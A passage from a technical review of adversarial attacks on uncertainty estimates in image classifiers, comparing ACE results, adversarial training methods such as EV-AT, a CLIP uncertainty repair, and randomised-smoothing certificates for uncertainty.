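| 67.3% | 0.823 | 0.655 | 0.668 | 0.599 |
| 66.6% | 0.818 | 0.642 | 0.724 | 0.635 |
| 66.1% | 0.830 | 0.676 | 0.777 | 0.745 |
| 63.9% | 0.840 | 0.348 | 0.943 | 0.914 |

Five of the networks kept some ability to recognise the CIFAR-100 images as unfamiliar, whereas the stabilising attack had completely broken undefended ensembles at the same budget in 2023. The sixth network did much worse than guessing, although its accuracy under label attack was only about two points lower than that of the network above it. It was also the best of the six at recognising digits, with or without an attack, so a test on digits alone would have made it look the safest.

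These results all concern the entropy of a single network's prediction. Ledda and colleagues chose entropy because nearly all publicly available robust networks are ordinary classifiers, which have no ensemble variance, dropout variance or vacuity to attack. They leave those measures to future research.

### Why ACE found less protection

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* had reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2021. Galil and El-Yaniv ran ACE on an ordinarily trained EfficientNetB0, an ImageNet classifier, and on a version trained with AdvProp, which adds adversarial images to the training data, mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary photographs. The table gives AURC times 1,000.

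| Access and ε | Ordinary training | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 69.1 | 73.4 |
| White-box, 0.00005 | 81.0 | 78.5 |
| White-box, 0.0005 | 291.5 | 144.7 |
| White-box, 0.005 | 553.3 | 569.9 |
| Black-box, 0.0005 | 78.8 | 77.9 |
| Black-box, 0.005 | 185.1 | 127.3 |
| Black-box, 0.05 | 300.9 | 295.5 |

At a white-box budget of 0.0005, ACE moved the ordinary network's AURC 45% of the way to its worst possible value, but moved the AdvProp network's only 14% of the way, the same as for the ensemble of ten ResNet50s. At 0.005, or 1.3 brightness levels, ACE moved both networks' AURCs 99% of the way. The AdvProp network's AURC was slightly higher only because that network makes slightly more mistakes, which raises the worst possible value.

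Galil and El-Yaniv concluded that standard adversarial training gives no significant robustness against ACE. They suggest that it concentrates on perturbations large enough to cross the decision boundary, and that training on ACE itself or on a range of smaller perturbations might work better. This explanation fits poorly with their own figures, because AdvProp helped at small budgets but not at the largest white-box budget. The black-box results are also more encouraging than their conclusion, since AdvProp prevented more than half of the increase in AURC at a budget of 0.005.

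The two papers disagree less than it seems, because they tested networks that aren't comparable. One tested a network trained with AdvProp to recognise clean photographs better, and the other tested RobustBench networks trained to withstand perturbation budgets of 4 or 8 levels. The papers also measured different effects. ACE uses the true labels to push right and wrong predictions in opposite directions, whereas the uncertainty span measures how far each prediction can move.

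The spans allow a rough guess at what ACE could do to a robust network. Four of the best CIFAR-10 networks had clean entropies spread fairly evenly between 0.6 and 1.8, and average spans of 0.35 to 0.38. An attacker who raised the entropy of a correct prediction and lowered that of a wrong one could typically swap their order if their entropies started less than about 0.37 apart. This would damage the ranking considerably but not completely reverse it.

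### Training on the evidence as well

In July 2026, *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* compared seven adversarial training methods, testing each with the same two network architectures and four kinds of image augmentation, and with three random seeds. Its main measure of uncertainty is AUGRC, the AURC variant mentioned earlier. Its main attack is AutoAttack, which runs several label attacks in turn.

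Accuracy was only weakly related to the quality of the uncertainty estimates. IKL-AT, for example, was more accurate than standard adversarial training over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images (69.9% against 68.1%), but its AUGRC was slightly worse (8.00 against 7.85). In another test, three strong methods could accept 26%, 23% and 18% of attacked images while keeping risk at or below 5%. Since they classified roughly half of the attacked images correctly, a perfect ranking by uncertainty would have let them accept more than half.

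AUGRC still depends partly on the number of errors. If a share r of the predictions is wrong, the best possible AUGRC is r²/2, so one can estimate how much of each score comes from poor ranking. The figures below are for the larger architecture on CIFAR-10 with basic augmentation, under AutoAttack. EV-AT is the method the paper proposes.

| Method | Accuracy | AUGRC | Best possible AUGRC | Excess |
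|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.6% | 12.3 | 11.7 | 0.6 |
| IKL-AT | 56.2% | 11.3 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| EV-AT | 55.4% | 10.7 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

Standard adversarial training, the oldest of the seven methods, made the most errors of these three, but its uncertainty estimates ranked them best. IKL-AT was more accurate but ranked its errors less well. EV-AT was nearly as accurate as IKL-AT and ranked its errors nearly as well as standard adversarial training.

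EV-AT, short for evidential adversarial training, trains an evidential network in three steps:

1. Run the clean image through the network to get the Dirichlet parameters α_k, and take their logarithms.
2. Use PGD to find the perturbation that changes those logarithms most, whether or not the label changes.
3. Update the network to lower the evidential loss on the clean image plus a penalty on the difference between the clean and attacked logarithms.

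The logarithms determine both the total evidence and the class probabilities, which are their softmax, α_k/S. The paper proves that if no log α_k changes by more than ρ, then S changes by at most a factor of e^ρ and each class probability by at most a factor of e^(2ρ). With ρ = 0.1, those limits are about 11% and 22%. Training makes such changes smaller on the training images, but it doesn't guarantee any particular ρ for a new image.

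The gains on CIFAR-10 are fairly consistent. Averaged over the four augmentations and over clean and attacked images, EV-AT had higher accuracy (71.8% against 70.3%) and a lower AUGRC (6.5 against 7.7) than the strongest of the other methods. Without the penalty, the network failed to learn, and its accuracy on attacked images was 1.0%. Penalising changes in the class probabilities instead of the logarithms gave an accuracy of 91.7% on clean images but 37.6% on attacked ones. On CIFAR-100 with basic augmentation, EV-AT was less accurate than IKL-AT under attack (27.8% against 30.8%).

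All the attacks in the evaluation (PGD with 20 or 100 steps, and AutoAttack) targeted the label, not the uncertainty. The attack on the evidence appeared only in training, and its value there is unproven. When *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* replaced it with an ordinary label attack, AUGRC improved slightly, from 6.67 to 6.38. Either the penalty accounts for most of the benefit, or the tests can't detect what the attack on the evidence adds.

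The results also depend on the choice of label attack. AutoAttack reduced the standard adversarially trained network's accuracy to 51.6% and raised its AURC to 15.4%. Under the PGD attack described earlier, the same kind of network had a higher accuracy, 54%, but a much worse AURC, 23.6%. This is probably because AutoAttack is designed to find any perturbation that flips the label, and may leave the image close to the boundary, while PGD keeps raising the loss after the label flips. In a comparison that used 100 PGD steps and scored every method by predictive entropy, EV-AT's lead on attacked images was smaller, at 13.1 against 13.4 for the next best method.

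EV-AT's penalty may also miss changes in the total evidence. An equal shift in every log α_k doesn't affect an ordinary Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between softmax outputs. EV-AT uses a variant called Improved KL, which was developed for ordinary logits and probably has the same limitation. The plain squared distance between the logarithms would capture the shift. It performed a little worse in the paper's tests (an AUGRC of 7.6), but only an attack on the total evidence could show whether it protects vacuity better.

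### Repairing CLIP

*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, from December 2025, applies a similar idea to the model that became more confident when label attacks fooled it. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog". The comparison gives a cosine similarity between −1 and 1 for each caption. The repair converts these into Dirichlet parameters:

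α_k = exp((cosine_k + 1)/0.07)

It then retrains CLIP's image network, but not its text network, on attacked images so that the whole Dirichlet distribution changes little under attack. Earlier methods mostly moved an attacked image's embedding closer to that of the correct caption, or matched softmax probabilities, which discard the overall level of the image-caption similarities.

After this training, uncertainty again rose with the difficulty of the input in tests with two label attacks and a budget of one brightness level. The paper also reports better calibration across its benchmarks, with competitive accuracy under attack. These results are empirical, and the paper's proofs about the conversion do not bound how far an attacker can move the evidence. They show only that every α_k is at least 1 and that the order of the classes stays the same.

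The conversion would also cause trouble in a fusion system that uses vacuity as an absolute number. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.2 with each of ten captions, so CLIP's scores don't favor any of them. Each α_k is then about 28 million, and the vacuity is about 0.00000004. Vacuity might still rank CLIP predictions against each other, but CLIP would appear to have far more evidence than a conventional evidential stream.

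### What a certificate guarantees

An experiment with attacks can't rule out a stronger attack. Certificates can, up to a stated perturbation size. In 2020, Kopetzki and colleagues adapted randomised smoothing, a way of certifying labels, to certify whether a Dirichlet model treats an image as familiar:

1. Choose an uncertainty threshold above which an image counts as unfamiliar.
2. Make many copies of the image, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and let the model's decisions on them vote.
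3. If a share p of the copies vote with the majority, no perturbation of Euclidean length below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change the outcome, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the certified length is 0.23, which is about one brightness level per value on a CIFAR-10 image if the change is spread evenly. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to a single run of the network. Because p is estimated from samples, the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty.

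Kopetzki and colleagues certified four Dirichlet models after ordinary training and after training with label attacks, uncertainty attacks or random noise. For the evidential network EvNet, the table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that the vote certified as familiar and the percentage of house-number images that it certified as unfamiliar.

| Training | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.1 | House numbers, σ = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.2 | House numbers, σ = 0.2 |
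|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.2 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 48.1 |
| Label attacks | 29.4 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 8.4 |
| Uncertainty attacks | 38.6 | 77.9 | 22.6 | 91.8 |
| Random noise | 58.9 | 92.9 | 56.6 | 74.4 |

Training on either kind of attack mainly improved one column at the expense of the other, and with label attacks the column that improved changed between the two noise levels. Random noise worked best for EvNet but did not work for every model. PriorNet trained the same way at σ = 0.1 certified 97.5% of the house numbers correctly but only 1.5% of the CIFAR-10 images.

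A certificate guarantees only that a decision is stable, so a wrong decision can also be certified. At σ = 0.1, EvNet's vote was wrong but certified for 68.3% of images after training on label attacks, compared with 43.0% after ordinary training. Kopetzki and colleagues consider such cases worse than adversarial examples, because the error persists throughout a neighbourhood of the image.

*Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) combines certificates for the label and the uncertainty to derive two radii. Within the first, the label stays the same and the uncertainty stays low, so an underconfidence attack has to exceed this radius. Within the second, the prediction either keeps its label or becomes uncertain, so an attack has to exceed this radius to cause a confident error.

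A fusion system that uses uncertainty as a weight needs limits on the uncertainty value, not just a guarantee of which side of a threshold it falls on. Median smoothing, which Kopetzki and colleagues used in 2021, can provide these limits. It reports the median uncertainty over copies of the image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. For any perturbation of length r, that median must stay between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) quantiles of the uncertainty scores for the original image's noisy copies, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If r is half of σ, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles.

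Suppose a camera network's predicted variance has a median of 0.20 over the noisy copies, and the 31st and 69th percentiles are 0.15 and 0.28. A weight of one over the variance is normally 5, and the attacker can only move it to between 3.6 and 6.7. Without this limit, the attack in the earlier three-stream example raised the weight tenfold. However, the method needs many forward passes for every input, so an evidential network loses its main advantage over ensembles and dropout.

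The limits are much weaker for perturbations as large as those allowed in most of the attacks above. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 brightness levels gives a perturbation of length r = 1.74. Even with very heavy noise (σ = 0.5), r is about 3.5 times σ, and the guarantee confines the median only to the range between the 0.025th and 99.975th percentiles. More noise would narrow that range of percentiles, but it would also obscure more of the image.
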